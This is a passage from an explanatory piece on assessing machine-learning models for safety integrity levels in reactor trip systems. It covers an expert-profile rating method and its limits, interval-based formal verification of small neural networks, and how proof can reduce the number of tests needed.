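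The examples gave plausible results. A conventional rule-based algorithm matched SIL 3, a simple explainable network matched SIL 2, and deep learning without explanations was unsuitable. Deep learning with some work on explanations matched SIL 1 in one calculation but was unsuitable in another.

The method could help developers find gaps early, but it should not decide a SIL. The simple network matched SIL 2 even though the requirement for hazard and risk analysis was completely unmet, and no assessor would accept a real safety function without that analysis. The profiles also reflect the judgement of a few experts, as the method's developers acknowledge. Nobody compared the ratings with how often the rated systems failed.

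### Proving part of the behaviour

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in a given range. For a small neural network, a verification tool can calculate the highest and lowest values each part of the network could produce. Suppose one unit doubles the temperature rise and subtracts the coolant flow. If the rise is between 3 and 5 and the flow is between 0 and 1, the result must be between 5 and 10. The tool repeats this calculation through the network. If the lowest possible final estimate is above the trip threshold, the model will trip for every combination of readings in that range, including those nobody tested.

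In larger networks, the calculated limits become too wide to prove anything, so the tool has to divide the range into smaller pieces. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of readings, which gives small models an advantage.

Engineers also have to state what they want to prove. If the model must always trip within a certain range of readings, a conventional rule could handle those readings instead. Proof is more useful for general properties that a conventional rule cannot replace, such as that a loss of coolant flow never lowers the model's estimate of danger. A model that lacks this property has probably learned something wrong.

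Engineers could also combine proof and testing. Suppose they prove that the model trips for every reading in a certain range, and 90% of runaways enter that range early enough for the trip to prevent an accident. The model can then miss up to 7.8% of the other runaways and stay within its SIL 2 allowance. Showing that it meets this limit takes 37 tests without a miss instead of 383, few enough that some might be laboratory experiments. The engineers would still need good evidence for the 90% figure, which would have to come from knowledge of the reactor because neither the proof nor the 37 tests would supply it.
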